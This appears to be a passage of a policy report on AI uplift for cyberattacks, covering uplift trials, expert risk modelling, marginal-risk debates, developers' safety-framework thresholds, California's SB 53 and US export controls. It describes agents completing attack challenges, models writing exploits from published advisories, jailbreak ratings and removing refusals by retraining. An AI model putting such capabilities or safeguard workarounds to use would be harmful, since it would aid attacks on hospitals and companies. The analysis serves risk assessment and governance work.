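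Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, partly because dividing 157 people by both skill and access to AI leaves small groups.

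The novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give beginners some basic skills and the motivation to keep going. The effect could matter more outside the laboratory, where it might keep would-be attackers from giving up at the first obstacle. But refusals slowed the participants. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those who did needed three or more follow-up requests. An attacker using a model retrained not to refuse would avoid this delay.

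In a hacking contest, the pattern of who benefited was nearly the opposite. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, on 36 challenges over three days. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot and less skilled teams did worse. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, Hack The Box counts 73.3 percent of the AI-assisted teams as successful, against 46 percent of the others. However, the agents weren't assigned at random, and teams that knew how to set them up may have been better to begin with, so the contest is much weaker evidence of uplift than a randomized trial of the same size would be.

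RAND's result was out of date before it was published. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process froze. In the original trial, people had up to eight hours and a chatbot, and almost all failed at the harder attacks.

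The follow-up had no human volunteers, so it doesn't strictly measure uplift. But if almost nobody can finish an attack and an agent can finish it for anyone who manages to install it, the uplift is close to the maximum. However, no one was defending the target systems, and in one run the agent used progress that a different model had already made on the same system.

A trial that finds little uplift covers only one set of models, used in one way. The follow-up shows that a developer that relied on RAND's figures in the spring of 2026 would have badly underestimated what its customers could already do.

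### Experts' estimates of yearly losses

Trials mostly measure whether people succeed at an attack. The damage also depends on how many people attack, how often they try, and how much each success costs. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine these factors by multiplication:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

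Suppose 50 gangs each attack ten companies a year, succeed 4 percent of the time and do $1 million of damage per success. The expected annual loss is $20 million. If a model lets each gang attack twice as many companies and raises its success rate to 6 percent, the loss triples to $60 million. A trial that measured only the success rate would not count the extra attempts.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group SaferAI and its collaborators, applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers first used historical records to estimate each factor for a baseline attacker who has no AI, or whose AI is too weak to help, and had a security expert review the figures. They also divided each attack into stages, such as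 getting in and spreading through the network. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so they calculated its chance of success by multiplying the chances for each stage, given success at the stage before.

They then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks on two hacking benchmarks. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. A computer simulation repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

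Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Covering all nine scenarios would have taken thousands of estimates, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. With AI as capable as the best models of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest uplift, because models can research an attacker's targets and write each one a personal email.

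In the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success differed by less than 6 percent on average and never by more than 15 percent. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

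The human estimates also had problems. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The phishing result is also less reliable than its first-place ranking suggests, because it came only from simulated experts and neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than those in the baseline. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

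In a LessWrong discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic argued that the number of attacks might rise sharply once an attack becomes profitable, and that defenders would spend more as their losses grew. A defender of the project agreed, but doubted that asking experts to estimate the total directly would work better. That seems right. The method is mainly useful for showing which factors the experts disagree about. They disagree most about how many attacks there will be, which no trial with volunteers can measure.

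### Large uplift from public pages

The phishing estimate illustrates why uplift and public availability are different tests. A good deal of what a model gathers about a target is probably on public websites, yet it may still help the attacker enormously. A model can also supply something new that makes almost no difference. The Larkspur examples fit into four cells:

| | Little uplift | Large uplift |
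|---|---|---|
| **Already public** | A model gives a skilled intruder an exploit that he could have copied from a free attack tool | A model teaches the warehouse clerk to use a researcher's published write-up |
| **Not public** | A model writes a new exploit for an attacker who can already take over the same servers with a public one | A model turns the advisory into the first reliable exploit, for a person who could not have written it |

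The tests give the same result for the skilled intruder, whom the model barely helps, and for the first reliable exploit, which is both new and useful. They give different results for the other two cases. SB 53 can correct the result for the redundant new exploit, because even though the exclusion doesn't apply, the developer can still argue that its model didn't materially contribute to the harm. The act has no similar correction for the clerk's lessons, because once the exclusion applies to them, it no longer matters how much they helped him.

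A hypothetical example shows how large that mistake could be. Suppose 200 would-be attackers each make one attempt against a hospital. With public sources alone, each has a 2 percent chance of success, so we would expect 4 successful attacks. With a model that draws only on public pages, the chance rises to 10 percent and the expected number to 20. The model adds 16 successful attacks, but if a court held that everything it provided was already public in much the same form, the exclusion would exclude all 20.

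A developer could fairly complain about being blamed for the first 4, which would have happened anyway. An uplift test would leave those out and count the other 16. The exclusion treats all 20 alike because it cannot distinguish an attacker who needed the model from one who didn't.

The requirement of a "substantially similar form" might save some of the 16, but mainly where the model combined fragments from many pages. (Attacks that people carry out themselves fall outside SB 53's cyber clause anyway, so for now the problem is more practical under the act's weapons provision.)

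A trial could help a court decide this question but couldn't settle it. Both groups can reach the same public pages, so a large uplift shows that the model did more than make those pages available. It might have found the right page, explained it, corrected mistakes, or done the tedious parts itself. Researchers could separate some of these effects by adding a third group that gets the relevant pages in a folder but no model. If 4 percent of that group succeeded, finding the pages would account for two of the eight percentage points of uplift, and the model's explanations and labour for the other six.

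An uplift trial measures only how useful the model's help was. To find out whether the information was public, someone would have to compare the model's answers with what was on the web on the day of the trial.

### Marginal risk and its critics

The argument that a model should be judged only by the risk it adds owes much to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper measures the marginal risk of open-weight models against closed models, existing technologies such as web search, or some other reference point. Rishi Bommasani, one of its lead authors, later worked on the report that California's legislators cited when they wrote SB 53's definition of harm.

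The framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, and then describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences, considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They stressed that this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increased risk.

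For cyber risk, they examined whether models could be used to find software flaws automatically. Attackers already had tools for this, including programs that feed software random input until it breaks. Defenders could use the same tools and had other protections, such as rewards for people who report flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way, and judged the marginal risk low. They treated writing malicious software as a separate threat that would need its own analysis.

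That was a reasonable judgement in February 2024, but it rested on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Open-weight models have since written working exploits from published security fixes, providing the evidence that was missing in 2024. It is less clear whether defenders have kept their advantage.

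The framework requires much more analysis than the exclusion does. Public availability matters in the fourth step, where a model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds nothing to the existing risk. But an analyst must also consider who the attackers are and what they could already do. The clerk would count as a new threat under the framework, even though he learned everything from a public page.

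Critics mostly accept comparing a model with a baseline but object to how people choose the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts two baselines, a world without modern AI and one that already includes the most dangerous models available. Under the second, each new model can look safe compared with the last even as the total risk becomes unacceptable.

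The hospital example shows how this could happen. Suppose each of 16 model releases raises the attackers' chance of success by half a percentage point, taking it from 2 to 10 percent. Each model adds one expected break-in among the 200 attempts, which nobody would call a catastrophe, but with the last model the expected total is 16 more than it would be without AI. A trial probably wouldn't detect the individual steps either, because researchers would need nearly 14,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 2 to 2.5 percent as reliably as in the earlier calculation.

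The LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* makes the harshest version of this criticism. It argues that a developer can make any marginal risk look acceptable by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. Competition makes this worse, because ten companies that each add 1 percent to the risk in a month add 10 percent between them. The post also compares this reasoning to a laboratory excusing its poor security because another laboratory is just as careless.

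A commenter objected to the arithmetic, using an example in which AI kills everyone. If any one of several developers could cause the disaster, adding another raises the total risk much less than simple addition suggests. In the example, going from two developers to three raised the chance of disaster by less than three percentage points, from 86 percent. The author conceded that the calculation had been naive but said it was more accurate for smaller risks. Cyberattacks are closer to that case, since an attack on one hospital doesn't prevent an attack on the next.

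GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls marginal risk a sensible approach in general but warns against using competitors' models as the baseline. A company may misjudge what a rival's model can do or how well the rival protects it. Even if companies judge their rivals correctly, they can raise the total risk by relaxing their safeguards in response to one another, through a series of increases that are each too small to notice.

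A baseline without AI has the opposite weakness. Almost everybody can now use some model, so a control group forbidden to use AI is unrealistic, and part of the uplift the trial measures may come from abilities that older models already gave attackers. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees worried both that an old baseline becomes unrealistic and that a moving one can hide how far abilities have risen.

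Researchers could report both figures by adding a third group that uses an older model. Comparing the new model's group with the internet-only group would show the total effect of AI, and comparing it with the older model's group would show what the new release adds. This would cost more, and few trials have enough participants for another group. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use different baselines, so two companies with equally capable models could report very different marginal risks.

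## The baselines developers set in their own safety frameworks

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets them choose their own thresholds. Developers are therefore often the first to decide, in their frameworks, how much to discount what is already public.

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two safety frameworks, one to comply with the law and one to state their own policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that its Frontier Compliance Framework would cover the act, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go further than the law or differ from it. OpenAI (2026) published its compliance document on May 28, 2026, and said that its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

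OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes the public-information exclusion only by reference, by covering catastrophic risks "as defined under" California's SB 53. It then describes cyber risk more broadly, including making attacks easier for malicious people, which SB 53's cyber clause leaves out. The document also has to satisfy the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which may explain the difference.

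### What each threshold compares a model with

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, collects the cyber thresholds of the Forum's members as of January 2026. The table gives the wording from these thresholds that comes closest to setting a baseline, except for Meta, whose wording comes from a newer document.

| Company | Key words | Baseline |
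|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "beyond other publicly available research or tools" | Public sources, as they change |
| OpenAI, High level | "removes existing bottlenecks" | Not stated |
| Anthropic | "significantly enhance or automate" | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | "additional expected harm" | Not stated |
| Meta | "substantially contribute" | Not stated |

Some of this wording may have changed since. Future AGI (2026), a vendor's comparison of frameworks, dates Google DeepMind's current version to April 2026 and reports that the company added a set of lower levels as an earlier signal. OpenAI promised in August to revise its Preparedness Framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), but it was still using the existing thresholds when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

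Amazon's threshold is the only one in the table with a stated baseline. A model reaches it by giving a moderately skilled person, roughly someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, material uplift that lets them discover new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* uses almost the same comparison for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and gives internet search as an example of an existing tool.

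Amazon's baseline is the closest of these companies' to the exclusion, but it is a test of uplift, so explaining a public write-up to somebody who could not otherwise have used it can still count. Amazon's wording also leaves unclear whether "tools" include other AI models, which SB 53 does not treat as public sources.

Meta used to ask whether a model would "uniquely" enable a threat scenario, a demanding test because it excluded any scenario that something else would also enable. If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, each could argue that its own was not unique. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* instead tests whether a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out a scenario that could end in catastrophe. Two models can both contribute substantially, so the new wording removes that argument, but it doesn't specify how to treat help that the attacker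 could have found online.

Some thresholds don't compare a model with other resources. For example, one outcome listed in Meta's earlier framework was an end-to-end automated break-in to a company-sized network with every patch installed and proper login protection. The test is whether a model can do this, so information on the internet matters only if it helps the model succeed.

### OpenAI's comparison with 2021

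OpenAI sometimes compares a model with the tools people had before modern chatbots. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at the High level for biological and chemical risk if the model gives novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". The compliance document repeats this threshold.

Neither document attaches a year to the cyber thresholds it applies to particular models. OpenAI's framework does refer to a year at an earlier step, which determines whether OpenAI tracks a kind of danger, such as cyber risk, at all. To be tracked, a danger must be "net new", meaning that the same attacker could not cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI. The framework gives tools "available as of 2021" as an example of existing tools.

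A baseline fixed at a particular year is useful because it shows what AI as a whole has added, however many models companies release. An attacker with the tools of 2021 had search engines, Metasploit and Exploit-DB but no ChatGPT.

The 2021 baseline fits biology better than computer security. Read literally, the tools and resources of 2021 exclude every exploit published since. A model that copied a 2024 Metasploit module would seem to provide enormous uplift, even though the attacker could have downloaded the module himself. A developer could avoid this by holding constant only the kind of help the attacker has, such as search engines and attack tools without AI, and letting him read newly published advisories.

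Amazon's moving baseline works for the Metasploit module, which becomes part of the baseline on the day somebody publishes it. But if the baseline also includes other companies' models, each release makes the next one look less dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

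OpenAI may relax its safeguards, but not its capability thresholds, if a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are decent, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met most of them.

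If a framework doesn't define its baseline, the developer can choose the comparison after seeing the test results. It may not choose the one that favours it. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. But an outsider who reads only the threshold can't tell whether the company compared its model with a search engine, a human expert or a model a competitor released last month.

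### One model, two years apart

Suppose a company has a model called Heron. It finds serious new flaws in Larkspur, the invented file-sharing server, and in a few other popular, well-maintained products. It writes reliable exploits for these flaws before the vendors can find and patch them. A user with some training can direct it. Heron can't do the same to many heavily defended critical systems, or plan a new kind of attack on them by itself, so it does not reach OpenAI's highest level, Critical.

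In 2024 no other model and no public tool can do what Heron does. By 2026 Heron has not changed, but anyone can download a model that does the same thing equally well. The table applies the companies' later wording to both years, because most of that wording did not exist in 2024, and is based on the assumption that the attacks could do enough damage to qualify.

| Test | Heron in 2024 | Heron in 2026 |
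|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Reaches the threshold | Reaches it only if other AI models don't count as public tools |
| OpenAI, High | Reaches it | Reaches it, unless "existing" means the bottlenecks still left in 2026 |
| A cyber test fixed at 2021 | Reaches it | Reaches it |
| Anthropic | Probably reaches it | Depends on an unstated comparison |
| Google DeepMind | Probably reaches it | Depends on what the harm is "additional" to |
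| Meta's earlier "uniquely" | Reaches it | Falls below it |
| Meta's "substantially contribute" | Reaches it | Probably still reaches it |
| SB 53's exclusion | Doesn't excuse the developer | Doesn't excuse the developer |

OpenAI evidently continues to apply its threshold after any model has removed a bottleneck, even though the next model strictly speaking has nothing left to remove. According to OpenAI's account of the Astra assessment, it first treated a model as High in February 2026 and strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch.

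The result under SB 53 is the same in both years because Heron's exploits are new and a foundation model doesn't count as a public source under the act. On this point the act is stricter than a company that measures itself against its competitors. A developer would be wrong to apply its own moving baseline when interpreting the act, although it could still argue that Heron no longer contributes materially to the risk.

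### Thresholds that pass over known flaws

Even if Heron could not find new flaws, it could still turn a published advisory into a reliable exploit overnight and use it against hospitals that never installed the patch.

This weaker Heron falls below Amazon's threshold in both years, whatever the baseline, because Amazon requires a model to help discover *new* flaws. It also falls short of the two hacking outcomes in Meta's earlier framework, which require either a fully patched network or a zero-day. OpenAI's High level covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and a server months behind on its updates hardly fits that description. A model can also reach High by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws that matter in practice, but here someone else made the discovery. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds are loose enough to include the weaker Heron.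 Anthropic, for example, lists zero-days only as one example of a sophisticated attack.

Several companies' frameworks therefore leave out much of the danger from known flaws without mentioning public information. In one respect they leave out more than SB 53's exclusion does. The exclusion would not normally cover an exploit that a model writes from an advisory, because that exploit is usually not public "in a substantially similar form", but a threshold that requires a new flaw or a hardened target still leaves it out.

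The Frontier Model Forum confirms that nearly every member treats the discovery of zero-days as a major increase in danger. One reason is that novel attacks are, in OpenAI's words, "unpredictable and scarce", and defenders can't install a patch that doesn't exist. But a patch didn't stop NotPetya, which spread partly by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed.

The lowest cyber tier in OpenAI's compliance document includes "assistance equivalent to publicly available resources", with requests for publicly documented exploit information as an example. It also includes material technical help to live operations that use known methods, including coordinated campaigns against several organisations. The tier therefore groups copying a public exploit with helping to run a campaign that uses it, whereas the public-information exclusion, at least on a narrow reading, would cover only the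 former.

The documents also use different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework reserves "severe harm" for the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The compliance document uses SB 53's much lower thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, yet its upper two cyber tiers repeat the framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. A model could therefore stay in the lowest tier and still help cause an incident large enough to meet the act's threshold. OpenAI matches its safeguards to a model's capability, so the tier may affect which safeguards the model gets.

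### A rating that fell because the flaw became public

None of the cyber thresholds the Frontier Model Forum collected repeats the statutory exclusion. Microsoft's is the closest after Amazon's. It rates a model's risk as low if the model helps people gather public information about cyber threats but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack. The forum treats gathering public information as part of attack planning, and recommends testing whether a model does it significantly better than other available resources. A developer that followed this advice would measure help that the exclusion might require it to ignore.

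In one documented case, a company lowered a cyber rating because the information was public. Anthropic published the case with the safeguards for its model Claude Fable 5, in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. Ratings run from zero to four and depend partly on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available, such as scanners and public exploit frameworks.

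Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool or model could find it then. A jailbreak that led to the same finding today would be rated zero, because Log4Shell is well known and every scanner detects it. Anthropic explains that the rating changes "because the baseline moved", even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

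That is sensible for finding Log4Shell, since vulnerability scanners already detect it. The example doesn't cover a model that writes a new exploit for Log4Shell or uses an old one to attack a hospital. Anthropic also wrote the scale to compare jailbreaks, and it is not an assessment of catastrophic risk under SB 53.

Unlike the act, the scale counts other AI models as part of the baseline. Anthropic's rules for what Fable 5 should refuse work similarly. The company treats finding a flaw as low risk if other models or tools can already find it, and tries to block only discoveries that other widely available models could not make.

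Anthropic is stricter about exploits. It notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch, so it blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically. It intends to allow questions about historical flaws. In practice, the company doesn't treat an exploit as public just because the advisory is public, which is also the better reading of the act.

Another limitation of the rating is that it gives the most weight to help that speeds up experts and less to help useful only to novices. Helping the warehouse clerk use a published write-up would therefore add little to a jailbreak's score, though most company thresholds are meant to cover cases like his. The Frontier Model Forum finds that these thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers and generally include little about the most skilled ones, who could do the greatest harm.

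In OpenAI's assessment of Astra, public availability affected the evidence but not the rating. OpenAI retested Astra on newer flaws, which it was less likely to have memorised, and had experts direct it to attack a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both, escaped the browser's protections and gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account. OpenAI rated it Critical on this evidence, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI did not need to settle on a baseline, because breaking a hardened system with an unknown flaw is hard to mistake for repeating public information.

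### Material uplift without a number

Most models fall well short of that, and for them much depends on words such as "material", "significant" and "substantial". No company in the first table sets a numerical threshold for its term. In RAND's trial, access to AI raised novices' completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points. One developer could call that increase material and another could dismiss it because almost nobody finished the harder attacks, without either contradicting its own framework.

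Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, in part because thresholds used words like "severe" that nobody could measure. The researchers argue that a stated tolerance gives outsiders a fixed point for judging whether a company has weakened its standards.

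The scores depend partly on judgement, and they measure what companies have written down, not what they do. Several frameworks have also changed since they were scored. But the complaint about wording doesn't depend on the scores, and other readers share it. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the clearer structure of OpenAI's 2025 revision, but its author was "moderately worried" about the thresholds, especially for cyber. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the developers, admits that "significant" is ambiguous and that this makes companies' results harder to compare. It also leaves open whether a small uplift to many novices should count the same as a large uplift to one attacker.

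The developers have reasons for avoiding numbers. The forum points out that flaws appear and get patched all the time, so a capability that looks advanced today may soon be routine for defenders. The same capability can help both attackers and defenders, so a developer also has to weigh the benefit to defenders. No single test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, and nobody yet knows which combination of results would. Anthropic similarly argues that legislation should require openness without locking in technical methods that may stop making sense. Stelling and colleagues concede that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is this uncertain.

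These are good reasons not to write "18 percentage points" into a framework, but much weaker reasons to leave out the baseline. A developer can keep "material" flexible and still state whether it means material compared with a search engine, free attack tools or other companies' models, as Amazon mostly does in seven words.

The omission has legal consequences in California, where the state can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a company decides that its model gives no significant uplift, and its framework defines neither "significant" nor the baseline, the attorney general would struggle to show that the company had violated it.

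## An older exemption for published exploit code: US export controls

US export officials have long had to decide which technical information is too public to control, and their rules on this are more detailed than SB 53 or any developer's framework. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires licences to export many "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. These rules don't cover most published software and technology.

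### What counts as published

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology counts as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include subscriptions anyone may buy, open libraries, conferences the interested public can generally attend, and public websites. Authors need no licence to send a manuscript to a journal's editors or an open conference's organisers, provided they intend it to become public if accepted.

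According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a conference can charge a fee and still count as open if the fee is reasonably related to its costs and the organisers intend that all interested and "technically qualified" people can attend. A talk that only specialists could follow can therefore be public, in contrast to the ordinary-person test in SB 1047.

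This definition would settle some of the questions that SB 53 leaves open. A forum that vets its members would not count as public. A paid exploit feed would count if anyone could buy it and redistribute the exploits, but a seller is unlikely to allow redistribution. EternalBlue's status is less clear, because the definition covers only unclassified software and a leak doesn't by itself declassify anything.

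US export controls still apply to two kinds of published material. The first is encryption software, unless it meets further conditions. The second, added in 2020, is any file posted online that a 3D printer or similar machine can turn directly into a gun or its main parts.

### The dispute over intrusion software

Security researchers began to worry about export rules after December 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added hacking and surveillance tools to its list. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the surveillance controls responded to reports linking Western technology to human rights abuses in countries such as Bahrain and Libya.

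The new controls relied on the term "intrusion software", which roughly means software that gets past a computer's defences and then takes or alters data, or makes a program follow an outsider's instructions. Many exploits fit that description. The controls covered the systems that generate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the software itself. An exploit for Larkspur, the invented file-sharing server, could therefore be exported freely, but a tool for sending it to hundreds of servers, or private know-how for writing it, could not.

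The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (May 2015) proposed to require licences to export these items to any country except Canada. The technology it proposed to control included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices". The bureau also planned to refuse most licence applications for items with zero-day or rootkit capabilities (a rootkit hides an intruder's presence).

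Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security specialist at Google, expected the company to need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences because its engineers in different countries discuss flaws by email, in bug trackers and in conversation. They argued that nobody should ever need a licence to report a bug to a company that can fix it.

The bureau had tried to reassure researchers that they could still exchange exploits. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, replied that researchers also need to explain why an exploit works and how to find others like it, and that the proposal would have controlled those explanations. Many of his graduate students were foreign nationals, and under export rules, giving a foreign national controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States.

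The exemption for published material didn't solve this problem, because a lot of useful security work is private. Bratus had to sign nondisclosure agreements to study the devices that run electricity grids. Trainers at security conferences teach paying students from unpublished materials.

Perversely, a researcher could have published full instructions for attacking Larkspur on the open web without a licence, but might have needed one to explain the same attack privately to Tarn's engineers abroad. The bureau's guidance did not clear this up. EFF (2015) pointed out that one answer in the guidance let researchers send working demonstration code to a vendor, while another controlled information on preparing an exploit for delivery.

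The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the proposal in response to almost 300 comments, and the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate, according to the bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2021). In December 2017 the members reworded the control on tools and excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Both exclusions apply only if the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw, handling the incident or coordinating that work, and the exchange serves that purpose. The negotiators dealt with the main complaint without changing what counts as public.

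The US rule that followed took effect in March 2022, and the bureau made final changes that May. Some commenters wanted the exclusions to cover researchers who routinely share information even when they have no particular flaw to fix. The bureau declined because it thought the rule didn't control much of what worried the commenters (Federal Register, 2022).

### What the rule still controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explain how the rule treats different kinds of exploit knowledge. Applied to Larkspur, the answers come out as follows:

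| Item | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Information about how a researcher found the flaw | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| The exploit | Not controlled | Not controlled by this rule, though arms rules may cover a military exploit |
| Know-how for developing the exploit | Not controlled | Controlled, except when shared for disclosure or incident response |
| A tool that delivers exploits and directs them on victims' computers | Not controlled | Controlled, though many exports need no licence application |

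Publication changes the answer only in the last two rows. The maintainers of a free attack framework generally don't need a licence because they publish it, while a company selling a similar private product might need one. Many commercial tools use encryption and fall under older encryption controls instead. A researcher can now explain an exploit privately to Tarn's engineers abroad so that they can fix the flaw, even if nobody publishes the explanation. But the exclusions don't cover training foreigners to exploit a particular flaw in support of offensive operations.

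Even for controlled items, a general exception allows most exports without a license application. It doesn't cover exports to embargoed countries or, usually, to government buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Exporters also can't use it if they have reason to know that the buyer will attack someone's system without permission.

The rule controls exports rather than hacking itself, so a consultant who runs a testing tool from a US server against a client's network abroad hasn't exported anything. SB 53's cyber clause has almost the opposite scope, since it covers attacks that a model carries out alone and leaves out advice to human attackers. The export exemption is therefore a better precedent for the act's weapons provision, where the harm usually depends on what a person learns, than for its cyber clause.

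### Why governments exempt published information

The simplest reason is that controls would be futile. If an official stopped an American company from sending a free attack tool to a buyer abroad, the buyer would download it from somewhere else. But the US government evidently doesn't consider all such controls futile, because it kept them on gun files and some encryption software after people had posted them. The argument also depends on the buyer, unlike the warehouse clerk, knowing how to use the download.

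Defenders also need to share what they know. The 2015 commenters warned that controls on know-how could cripple legitimate research, and in later guidance the bureau called the rapid sharing of such material vital. This need is a good reason not to make researchers apply for licences, but a weaker reason to leave a risk out of a developer's assessment, because an assessment doesn't stop anyone from sharing. The need would matter more if developers responded to the law by training their models to refuse questions about published flaws, because administrators ask those questions as well as attackers.

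The constitutional argument draws heavily on a dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he needed one for the source code, a set of instructions in English, and an academic paper about the method. It later dropped the requirement for the paper. After the Commerce Department took over these controls, its rules exempted printed source code but controlled the same code on a disk or the internet.

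In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges held that these licensing rules violated the First Amendment. They found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can make a computer do something, but the majority held that a little functionality does not remove the protection for speech. It found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, could delay indefinitely by referring an application to the president, and faced no review by a court.

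The decision is a limited precedent for exploits. The judges expressed no opinion on object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, and Snuffle was an incomplete demonstration that couldn't encrypt anything by itself. A finished attack tool resembles a scientific paper much less than Snuffle did. The full court also withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling doesn't bind anyone.

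Bernstein's objection also concerned permission to publish. SB 53 requires no such permission, so the objection probably would not apply to the act even without the exclusion. The objection would have had more force against SB 1047, which could have barred a company from releasing a model.

### Bomb-making instructions that were already public

The Department of Justice (1997) addressed the argument about public information more directly. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Congress considered restricting bomb-making instructions and told the department to study the question. Its staff found that the Library of Congress held at least 50 publications largely about explosives and similar weapons, and that more than 110 texts were available through a single website. One suspect in Kansas admitted building his bombs from an article in *Reader's Digest*.

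The department concluded that the government almost certainly could not ban the general publication of such material. It relied on *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), in which the Supreme Court held that a newspaper could not be punished for printing a rape victim's name it had lawfully obtained. The department read the case to mean that a restriction serves little purpose when "similar or equivalent information" is widely available elsewhere. That standard is close to SB 53's test of "substantially similar form".

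But the department treated deliberate help to a particular criminal differently. A professor may give architecture students the plans of a bank, but someone who gives the same plans to robbers to help them is an accomplice if they carry out the robbery, even if the plans came from a textbook or a newspaper. The person is punished for assisting a crime, whether or not the robbers could have found the plans themselves.

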